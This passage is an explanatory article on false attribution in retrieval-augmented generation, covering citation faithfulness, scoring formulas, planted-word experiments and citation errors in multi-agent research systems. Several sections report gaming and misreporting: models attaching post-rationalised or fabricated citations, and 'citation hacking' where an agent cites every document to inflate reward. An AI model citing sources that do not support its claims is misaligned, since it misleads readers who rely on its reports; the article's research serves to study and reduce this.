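# False attribution in retrieval-augmented generation: citing evidence that does not support the claim

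## What is a false attribution?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question with retrieved text placed in its input. Many RAG systems add citations to the statements in their answers so that readers can look up the evidence. A false attribution is a citation that links a claim to a real passage that does not support it. The error is easy to miss because the passage is often on the right subject, and a reader has to read it closely to find that the claim is not there.

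In a RAG system, a retriever (a search component) compares the user's question with a collection of documents, which engineers have already cut into short passages, and returns the k passages that match best. The software then combines instructions, the question and the numbered passages into a prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt. When instructed to cite its sources, the model also writes markers such as [2] after its statements, each giving the number of one passage. Real systems add further stages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline modeled on those in industry, in which a second model reranks the passages before the best of them reach the model that writes the answer.

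Standard RAG has no means of attribution until developers add one, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. They surveyed 134 papers and found in-line citation markers in 62% of them. Much depends on how developers ask for citations. For the experiments in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instructed a model to cite the supplied document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its parametric memory (what a model learned in training and can state without any passage) without a citation. A format demand, by contrast, is any instruction, template, score or reward that calls for citations whether or not evidence exists. It discourages abstention, which means declining to answer, or leaving a claim out or uncited, because the evidence is missing.

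In an invented example, a doctor asks whether drug A needs a lower dose in patients with kidney disease, and the system's instructions require a citation after every sentence. The retriever returns three passages. Passage 1 is about drug A in heart failure, passage 2 is about halving the dose of drug B in kidney disease, and passage 3 is a general account of kidney disease. The model writes, "Halve the dose of drug A [2]." None of the passages contains a kidney dose for drug A, so the system should have abstained. Even if the advice is correct, the citation is false because passage 2 is about a different drug.

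### Support and provenance

A claim is a single factual statement that a reader can check on its own. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would accept that the claim follows from the passage. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, use a test from earlier work. For evidence E to support a statement s, the sentence "according to E, s" must be true. For example, "According to passage 2, doctors should halve the dose of drug A" is false, so passage 2 does not support the claim about the dose.

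Provenance is the origin of a claim, either the retrieved passages or the model's parametric memory, and is separate from support. An entailment checker, a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, compares only the two texts, so it can assess support but not provenance. Van Dort and Heuss write that such methods can be used to answer "Could this source support the claim?" but not "Did this source cause the claim?"

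Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, joined the two questions in a definition of citation faithfulness. Let P be the set of retrieved passages, c the claim behind a statement, and p the passage that the statement cites. The citation is faithful if:

- p belongs to P, so the system did retrieve it;
- p supports c;
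- p causally affected c.

They call a citation "correct" if its passage supports the claim, and correctness is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The causal condition can be read as a counterfactual, meaning that if someone changed the relevant information in p, the model should produce a different statement or reach the same one in another way.

One example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1, 2]". Document 1 contains that sentence, while Document 2 contains the remark that Berlin has the best night-life. There are four possible cases, depending on whether a cited document supports the claim and whether the model drew the claim from that document.

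| | The claim came from the cited passage | The claim came from parametric memory |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the claim | Faithful citation. The model took "Berlin" from document 1 and cites document 1. | Correct but post-rationalised. The model produced "Berlin" from memory and cites document 1, which agrees. |
| The passage does not support the claim | False attribution. A passage reporting only that Bonn is no longer the capital steered the model to "Berlin", and the model cites that passage. | False attribution, post-rationalised. The model produced "Berlin" from memory and cites document 2, where the word happens to occur. |

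The Bonn passage comes from a figure in the same paper, which includes a citation to context that the model used but that does not contain the statement.

A post-rationalised citation is a citation added to a claim that the model produced from memory. It can be correct (document 1) or wrong (document 2). *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for citations that are correct but not faithful, because a check of support cannot catch them. The wider sense is more convenient because it describes only where the claim came from and leaves support as a separate question.

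The model may have written "Halve the dose of drug A [2]" by applying passage 2's advice about drug B to drug A, or by producing the advice from memory and citing the passage with the closest wording. Passage 2 influenced the claim only in the first case, but the answer reads the same and the citation is a false attribution in both. A model can also take a claim from one passage and cite another. The table does not include this case, but it is also a false attribution if the cited passage does not support the claim.

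Researchers disagree about how much provenance matters when the cited passage supports the claim. Buchmann and Gurevych take corroboration to be the goal of citations. That is enough for a reader checking a single claim, since document 1 confirms Berlin however the model reached that answer. Van Dort and Heuss instead consider a reader who lacks the expertise to assess the documents. They describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The answer is sound in this case, but the citation gives no assurance that the system would have followed the document if it had contradicted what the system recalled. A reader who cannot check the sources relies on the system to follow them.

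### Other faults in citation

A fabricated reference is a citation to a source that does not exist. It is easier to expose than a false attribution, because a search for the source finds nothing. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions for AI agents, about 0.7% of 4,863 citations pointed to nothing, whereas 15.9% of the citations to real sources did not support their claims. The second figure is less certain because a language model judged whether the sources supported the claims. A system that cites by passage number has little opportunity to fabricate sources, and Wallat and colleagues saw no invented document numbers in their experiment. But retrieval does not rule out fabrication, because production systems may generate web addresses from parametric memory instead of from browsing (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep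 Research Agents*, 2026).

An unsupported claim with no citation is also a different fault. If the model had written "Halve the dose of drug A" without a citation, the advice would have been just as unsupported, but the answer would not have misrepresented any passage.

Whether an answer is true is also a separate question from whether the cited source supports it. Suppose a retrieved document wrongly names Bonn as Germany's capital. If a model answers "Bonn" and cites the document, the answer is wrong but the citation is faithful, because the error is in the source. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the same document, it has given a right answer with a false attribution. Checking only whether the answer is true will not catch this. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a correct fact carries the wrong source number and a reader who tries to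 verify it finds conflicting information.

Some citations are useless even though they may be correct. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user asking how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know. Such citations distort scores that average over all citations, because each one receives credit.

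### Hard cases

The definition of support leans on a "careful reader", and some cases test how much that reader may bring along.

Partial support is the most common difficulty. For example, a passage that recommends halving the dose of drug A in severe kidney disease might be cited for the claim that doctors should halve it in all kidney disease. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews retrieval methods, some of which grade claims as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. The middle grade is accurate, but it doesn't show which part of the claim lacks support. Where possible, it is better to split the sentence into smaller claims. In this example, the passage supports the claim about severe disease, but citing it for milder disease is a false attribution.

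In the drug A example, the cited passage is on the right topic but about the wrong drug. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the text a citation marker is attached to from the underlying claim, which is what the source must support. The marked text is often short, such as "tallest" in an answer about penguins, where the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. Passage 2 contains the words "halve the dose", but not the claim that doctors should halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease. A reader may fairly supply common knowledge, for instance that a brand name and a generic name refer to the same drug. But it is not common knowledge that drug A behaves like drug B, so the doctor needs evidence for it.

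Sometimes a claim needs more than one passage to support it. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Document 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The two documents support the answer only in combination, so the fair test is to judge a claim against all its cited passages together. Citing only document 4 leaves the evidence incomplete, and citing document 3 alongside it adds a false attribution because document 3 contributes no evidence.

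Two common scores measure how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements in the answer that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. The answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1, 2]" has full recall because document 1 is sufficient. The false attribution to document 2, which is about night life and adds no support, lowers precision to one half but doesn't affect recall.

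Whether an attribution is false also depends on the size of the cited unit. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for legal briefs, has a category for incorrect pincites, where the lawyer names the right case but the wrong page. Such an attribution is false if the evidence is the cited page, but may be correct if the evidence is the whole judgment. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, so figures from different studies can be based on quite different amounts of text for the reader to search.

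### Names for the fault

Neither "false attribution" nor the related terms have a settled technical definition. Dassen and colleagues define "citation hallucination" as misattribution to an incorrect or fabricated source, which covers two different faults. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) uses the same term for invented references and corrupted bibliographic details. *GhostCite* (2026) uses "ghost citations" for references that never existed. *Who Checks the Citations?* separates citations of non-existent cases from "content misrepresentation", where the case is real but does not support the proposition. Content misrepresentation is the same fault as false attribution. Writers on legal research tools also use "misgrounded", and the plainest term in use is "unsupported citation".

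"Citation failure" is the term most likely to mislead, because Buchmann and Gurevych apply it only where the response is valid but the cited evidence is incomplete. If no combination of the retrieved documents supports the response, they call it a response failure, because no choice of citations could have supported it. "Halve the dose of drug A [2]" is therefore not a citation failure in their sense, even though the citation is false.

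Taxonomies of RAG errors do not help much in defining false attribution. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) sorts attribution errors into three types and traces inaccurate citations to irrelevant documents or to conflicts between the documents and parametric memory. Zhao and colleagues list six types of hallucination, including "unverifiability", which often results from loosely related references. Leung and colleagues distinguish 16 errors by the stage that causes them. None is a wrong citation, but several of their examples show how one could arise. When asked which exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, their system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. It should have abstained. If it had been required to cite a source, one of those passages would have been the obvious choice.

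In an audit, a third party traces each claim to the evidence cited for it and checks whether the evidence supports the claim. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to classify whether about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines were supported by the articles they cite. An auditor can reject "Halve the dose of drug A [2]" by reading passage 2 alone. But the auditor cannot distinguish a faithful citation of document 1 from a post-rationalised one by reading, because the text is identical in both cases. Van Dort and Heuss therefore argue that auditors must also examine the computation that produced the answer.

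## How does a system choose which passage to cite?

The retriever selects the passages a model can cite before the model writes "Halve the dose of drug A [2]". It ranks passages only relative to one another, so it still returns the top three when the collection contains nothing about drug A in kidney disease. Many systems use BM25, a formula that gives a passage a higher score for sharing words with the question, and every passage in the example shares some.

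Later stages often keep a fixed number of passages too. In their citation faithfulness experiment, Wallat and colleagues retrieved 30 passages per question with BM25, reranked them with a second model and passed the top five to the language model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave five BM25 passages per question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For 186 of their 499 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, all five passages came from the same document, so the model had little choice of source. They instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and it did so for 149 of the 499 questions. A model can therefore reject a set of passages if the instructions allow it, though the count doesn't show whether it rejected the right ones.

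### Three designs

Once the passages are in the prompt, a system can choose its citations while it writes, after it has written, or before it starts.

In the most direct design, the model writes the citations along with the sentences. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from the tokens that are probable given everything before it. It produces citation markers the same way. After "Halve the dose of drug A", an opening bracket is probable because the instructions require a citation, and "2" is probable because passage 2 contains similar words. No separate step compares the finished claim with passage 2. *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a method of this type, describes the approach as efficient because it needs a single pass, but dependent on how precisely the model follows the prompt's format.

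Other systems write the answer first and attach citations afterwards. In the simplest version, the model answers from parametric memory and the software then searches for evidence. In another, the model answers from retrieved passages without citing them, and a second search supplies the sources. Wallat and colleagues regard both versions as unfaithful by design, since the search for sources has no access to how the model reached its answer. *C²-Cite* describes a third version, in which software traces the sources of a finished answer from signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. This is slower, but the same objection doesn't apply in the same way, because the method tries to recover where the answer came from.

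Attachment by search usually relies on similarity. The software turns the claim c and each passage p into a form it can compare, computes a similarity score for each pair, and cites the passage with the highest score:

cited passage = the p in P for which sim(c, p) is largest

Suppose that for the claim "Halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" the scores are 0.62 for passage 1 (drug A in heart failure), 0.81 for passage 2 (halving drug B in kidney disease) and 0.55 for passage 3 (kidney disease in general). The software cites passage 2. It would still cite a passage if the scores were 0.12, 0.09 and 0.04, because the rule selects the highest-scoring passage, however low its score, unless P is empty.

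A cut-off lets the software cite nothing when no passage scores high enough. If the cut-off is 0.85, the claim about drug A gets no citation, which is the correct result. But the score measures resemblance, and a passage about the wrong drug can closely resemble the claim. Suppose the collection did contain the right evidence, worded as "Patients with renal impairment should receive 50% of the usual amount of drug A". This passage supports the claim but shares few words with it, so it might score only 0.78. A cut-off of 0.85 would reject it, while a cut-off of 0.75 would accept both it and passage 2, so the cut-off can't separate the two passages.

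In the remaining design, the system first selects the passages that bear on the question, then writes from those alone. In the example, the selection step should find no such passages, and the system could abstain before writing a claim that needs a source. This works only if the selection step can return nothing. If it has to return its best candidate, the system still ends up using passage 2.

The final answer may also cite different documents from the ones selected. Command R+, which Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents, works in four steps: it predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations. It combines elements of all three designs. Wallat and colleagues compared the documents selected in the second step with those cited in the final answers. In their table, 820 of 1,430 answers cited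 every selected document, 522 cited only some of them, 12 cited a document outside the selection and 76 cited nothing. (Their text gives 46% as the share of selected documents that the model cited, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.) Answers rarely cited documents outside the selection, but the selection did not reliably predict which documents an answer would cite.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. It found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of the answer has citations) and citation correctness. In both designs, retrieval had the largest effect on quality. If the supporting evidence is not among the retrieved passages, neither design can cite it.

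### Do a few matching words attract a citation?

A model that cites while writing could in principle choose which passages to cite by their meaning. To test whether Command R+ did this, Wallat and colleagues planted words in documents unrelated to the claim.

The researchers first had the model answer questions from Natural Questions with citations. From each answer they took a short cited statement, typically about four tokens long, and appended it to another document. Then they asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model originally cited documents 1 and 2 for the actor's name. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited documents 1, 2 and the Nixon passage.

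They altered three kinds of document: random ones, ones the model had predicted to be relevant but not cited, and ones it had cited for a different statement. Because the new prompt sometimes changed the answer, they counted only the cases in which the model produced the original statement again.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Original statement came back | Altered document cited |
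|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the same three percentages. The text of both versions gives a fraction only for the random documents (116 of 936), and the other counts in the table come from a chart in the published version. The percentages would be 9%, 39% and 35% if they were calculated from all the cases, including those in which the statement changed.

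According to the abstracts of both versions, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of doctored documents of one kind that the model cited, so it measures how susceptible the model is to matching words. Ordinary RAG prompts don't contain doctored documents, so the figure doesn't show how many citations in a normal answer are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets and, as a control, ran the same prompts without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

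When the planted words were in a passage that the model had not cited before, it cited that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets built on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These rates are much lower than Khan and Bhuyan's 57%, but the two tests differ in more than the model. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a model had to drop the original citation to cite the planted passage, whereas Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those in which the wording changed.

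Khan and Bhuyan's control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Counting citations to these documents anywhere in the new answer makes planting words in them look very effective, with citation rates of 79% to 90%. Without the planted words, however, the rate was 100%, because the documents were selected for having been cited. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so the flaw may not affect their 55% figure, but they ran no control that would settle it. Their figure for random documents looks safer, because models in Khan and Bhuyan's control runs cited a foreign passage with no planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

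These experiments are good evidence that matching words can produce a false attribution. The Nixon passage does not support any claim about *Rocky*, even with an actor's name at the end, but the model cited it anyway. The experiments are weaker evidence for post-rationalisation, which is a claim about where the answer came from. The model may have read "Carl Weathers" in documents 1 and 2 and written its answer from them, in which case its only error was to cite the Nixon passage as well because the name also occurred there.

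The test also calls for caution because it assumes that adding a document does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require looking inside the model. Khan and Bhuyan suggest another explanation, that the model may cite the doctored passage because the prompt tells it to answer from the passages and the words do appear there. They have not checked by hand how often each explanation fits. Either way, the citation fails as evidence because a careful reader would not accept that the cartoon summary supports the claim about the film.

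### Inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss examined the inside of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the parts of the network that produce a citation marker. They ran each question twice. In the "clean" run, the prompt included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the "corrupted" run, it included a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. After giving its answer, the model can open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The network gives each possible token a score called a logit, and van Dort and Heuss measured the tendency to cite by the difference between these two tokens' logits.

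They then used a technique called activation patching. As the network processes a prompt, each layer computes sets of numbers (activations) and passes them on to later layers. The experimenter copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, leaves everything else unchanged, and observes how far the logit difference moves. To compare results across examples, van Dort and Heuss normalised them:

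score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the corrupted run's difference to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying that activation restores half of the tendency to cite. A score of 0 means copying had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

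The patching results suggest that citation depends on matching an entity in the question to the same entity in the document. When the document mentions Uganda, early layers of the network process the name and pass information to the point where "Uganda" appears again in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as an internal flag that the entity in the question also occurs in the document. Components in the middle layers then add to the signal. Corrupting just one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring just one typically recovered only 10% to 30%, which suggests that several conditions must hold together before the model cites.

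The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive for the citation, though they should have been central if the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the citation may come from a shallow heuristic running alongside the process that produces the answer. But they did not map the answering process, so they could not test how far the two overlap, and they did find late signals converging at the answer position. Their result casts doubt on the idea that a citation records where the answer came from, but it doesn't establish that the two processes are separate.

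The choice of distractors also limits the finding. They matched the relevant documents in form and type of fact but named different entities, so the name alone was enough to tell them apart. A harder test would use a document that names the right entity but reports a different fact about it. Passage 1 in the running example is such a document. It is about drug A, but in heart failure, and a rule that only matched entities would accept it.

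Van Dort and Heuss also tried to control citations by scaling the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying those of a different set of components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations, too few cases for a reliable rate, and made the answers slightly less accurate. Across the whole dataset, amplifying the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and damping them reduced both. The components seem to regulate how readily the model cites rather than recognise whether a passage supports a claim.

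These results come from one eight-billion-parameter model, tested on short questions about single facts with one document per prompt. When van Dort and Heuss applied the same amplification to 6,808 questions that require several documents, the share of answers citing all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components still had some influence, but the model nearly always failed to cite the correct set of documents.

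Information about a document can also affect whether a model cites it, even when that information has no bearing on whether the document supports the claim. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labelled each document in the prompt as written by a human or by a language model, and then swapped the labels. Each question had only one relevant document among those retrieved, and they measured the share of cited documents that were relevant. When the relevant documents were human-written, this share was 59.9% for Llama 3 under the true labels and 44.8% under the swapped ones. Mistral and GPT-4 also favoured documents labelled as human-written. All three models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

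### Systems with several agents

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, divide the work among several agents (language models with separate roles). A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent rewrites the text it receives and has to keep each citation with the right claim, so every handover adds a chance that a claim ends up beside the wrong source.

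Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation mistakes to individual agents in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They ran 20 research tasks and used a language model to compare sampled sentences with the input of the agent that wrote them. Their method sorts mistakes into four types:

- a claim that the agent's input does not support (a hallucination);
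- a claim that relies on input without a citation;
- a claim that had a citation in the input but lost it;
- a claim that kept some of the citations it needs but not all.

Only some of these are false attributions, such as a hallucinated claim that carries a citation.

Agents made few mistakes when they copied from or summarised one document at a time, and far more when they combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the searcher's snippets from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries of several pages and 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher agent's notes. The orchestrator's error rate was 30.9%, lower than that of the summaries or the notes. Yet Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

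This is partly because much of what the earlier agents write never reaches the report. The tracing method probably contributes too, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent whose output fails the check. If the orchestrator garbles a claim that was already wrong in the notes, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone. The figures are useful for deciding where to look first for errors in a report, but they may understate how many began earlier.

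Some errors pass through the system without any later agent making a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a searcher invented a claim that the original page did not support, and the researcher agent and the orchestrator both reproduced it accurately. In TrajectoryKit, the fault was more often in the last step. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports, and one recurring error was a precise, invented statistic cited to a source that did not contain it.

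The quality of the models may matter more than the division of labour. TrajectoryKit runs a small model in every role, while the other two systems give their orchestrators stronger models than their researcher agents. Hirsch and colleagues did not run one system with different models, so they could not separate the two effects. Their automatic judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

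An agent can also read a page correctly and still apply it to the wrong question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that search agents sometimes answer the user's question with true evidence about a closely related one. For example, a model might present sound advice about drug B as advice about drug A.

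## Does requiring citations lead a model to cite irrelevant evidence?

If none of the retrieved passages supports a claim, a model that has to cite something for it can only cite a passage that does not support it. In the drug A example, the model could obey the instruction to cite every sentence by dropping its advice or by attaching one of three irrelevant passages. Requiring citations causes false attributions only if the same model, given the same question and passages, would make fewer of them without the requirement. Some scores and training rewards favour unsupported citations, and models invent more references when a prompt asks for sources. But the main experiments tested references recalled from memory, so this causal effect is plausible in RAG but has little direct evidence.

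### Forms of format demand

The simplest way to require citations is to put an instruction in the prompt. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) told models to "Cite at least one document and at most three documents in each sentence" for ALCE, an early benchmark of answers with citations. The prompt warned that some search results might be irrelevant, but it gave no instructions for a sentence that none of them supported. *VeriCite* (2025) uses a similar prompt that requires citing at least one passage in each sentence.

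Some prompts let the model decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. *CiteEval* (2025) requires citations only for sentences with factual claims, and its prompt instructs the model to reply "No answer is found" if the passages cannot answer the question. However, it gives no instructions for cases where the passages support only part of an answer. *MPR-CiteG* (2026) uses a separate citation prompt, which instructs the model to identify the most relevant supporting document for each sentence. Like a similarity search without a cut-off, this prompt can lead the model to cite the closest match even when no document supports the sentence.

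Other prompts require a fixed number of references, such as exactly five. An output schema, a template that the model's output has to fit, can have the same effect. If every claim has a source field that accepts only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the model cannot validly leave the field empty. Demonstrations (worked examples placed in the prompt) can imply a requirement without stating it. Gao and colleagues put two demonstrations before each question. If every sentence in such demonstrations ends with a citation, the model has no example of what to do when the evidence is missing.

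Developers can also build the citation requirement into training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025), which applies this method to deep research, includes a format reward that is zero if the answer cites nothing and otherwise equals the share of cited identifiers that match retrieved snippets. An irrelevant snippet therefore counts as much as a supporting one. A language model separately judges whether the evidence supports each cited claim fully, partially or not at all, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. But its precision check tests only whether the evidence is relevant, so Passage 2 could well pass for the claim about drug A.

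*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a format reward that rises with the number of citations:

format reward = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Q is the share of cited identifiers that are real, multiplied by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful. The term d measures how widely and evenly the citations spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. If Q is 1 and d is 0.5, an answer with three distinct citations scores 0.85 and an answer with six scores 0.95. A model that has found three useful passages can therefore raise its score by citing three more. None of these terms measures whether the cited passages support the claims, although the training separately rewards the quality of the content.

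*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the risk of "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every retrieved document to maximise its coverage score. To discourage this, the agent's reward includes a penalty for irrelevant citations.

### How ALCE scores citations

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. TRUE, an entailment checker with 11 billion parameters, then tests whether the statement's cited passages, joined together, entail it. The statement's recall is 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citations. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

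Precision applies to each citation. The checker treats a citation as irrelevant if two conditions hold:

- the cited passage alone does not entail the statement;
- the statement's other cited passages still entail it without this one.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. The citation to passage 2 scores 0 if passage 2 alone does not support the sentence but passages 4 and 5 together do. If the three passages together fail to support the sentence, all three citations score 0, even if one of them supports part of it.

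Researchers often combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, F1, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An uncited sentence always has a recall of 0, even if it is only "I'm happy to help". Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence in their models' answers needed a citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the rule penalises sentences that need none, and proposes revised scores. For one set of answers from GPT-3.5, the revised formulas raise recall from 23.7% to 26.1% and precision from 39.5% to 72.3%. Recall and precision scores are therefore hard to compare when they were calculated with different formulas.

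### When does an unsupported citation pay?

Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Eight of them each have one correct citation, and the other two have no evidence in the retrieved passages. The system can leave those two uncited, cite a passage for each anyway, or delete them. Suppose also that the checker has a 0.3 chance of wrongly accepting an unsupported citation. The expected scores are:

| Treatment of the two sentences | Recall | Precision | F1 |
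|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them uncited | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| Cite a passage for each | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Delete them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Citation F1 is higher when a system leaves an unsupported claim uncited than when it cites irrelevant evidence for it, and highest when it deletes the claim. A benchmark therefore needs other scores to discourage systems from deleting useful content. Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts on ALCE: returning the top passage as the answer with a citation to itself, and returning only the passage's first two sentences. Both earned almost perfect citation scores, but the first scored low on fluency because it was unnaturally long, and the second scored low on correctness because it covered too little.

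The general rule for F1 follows from counting. Let n be the number of sentences, k the number of citations and s the number that the checker accepts, with at most one citation per sentence. Recall is s/n and precision is s/k, so F1 simplifies to 2s/(n + k). Adding a citation to an uncited sentence, with a chance q of acceptance, changes the expected score to 2(s + q)/(n + k + 1). This is an improvement only if:

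q > s/(n + k), which is half the current F1

In the example, half of 0.889 is about 0.44, so adding a citation with a 0.3 chance of acceptance lowers the expected score. The same citation can raise the expected score of a weaker answer. An answer with ten sentences and five citations, three of which the checker accepts, has an F1 of 0.40. Adding the citation raises its expected F1 to about 0.41. F1 therefore discourages unsupported citations least in answers whose citations are already poor.

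If a model is scored on recall alone, citing a source for an unsupported sentence raises its expected score whenever the checker has any chance of accepting the citation. With s of n sentences already supported and a probability q of acceptance, the expected score rises from s/n to (s + q)/n, and a rejected citation carries no penalty. Extra citations on a supported sentence don't lower the score either, provided that the added text does not confuse the checker. But selecting for recall need not make citations worse in practice. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%. However, choosing among four ordinary answers applies only mild pressure, and training a model on the score could have a different effect.

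A training reward can set the incentive directly. Suppose a model earns 1 for an accepted citation, loses c for a rejected one and loses f for a missing one. Citing earns q − (1 − q)c on average, while leaving the sentence uncited earns −f. Citing pays when:

q > (c − f)/(1 + c)

| Penalty for a rejected citation (c) | Penalty for a missing citation (f) | Citing pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
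| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose an accepted citation earns 1, a rejected one loses c, and a missing one loses f. If f is at least as large as c, citing is worthwhile whenever the probability of acceptance, q, is above zero, so the reward trains the model to cite whatever it has. If the model can instead delete the sentence and earn 0, citing is better only when q exceeds c/(1 + c), regardless of f. That threshold is 0.5 when c is 1. But a reward for completeness would also penalise deletion, and could restore the incentive to cite.

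These calculations concern the scores, and a model will not necessarily cite in the way that scores highest. The score can affect a model's citations only if developers trained the model on it or used it to choose between models, prompts or answers.

### What happens when a prompt asks for references?

The largest experiment on this comes from Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, who registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. It used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source at all. Twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) answered each question under four prompts, which makes 43,200 answers. All were open-weights models, meaning that anyone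 can download them, and none had access to retrieval. The prompts were:

- a neutral prompt with only the question;
- a prompt expecting at least two academic citations;
- a prompt permitting abstention, which said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation;
- a length-matched prompt, which asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources.

Nine of the checkpoints had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. For these, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 34% under the neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Longer answers leave more room for references, but the share was 45% under the length-matched prompt, so length alone does not explain most of the rise.

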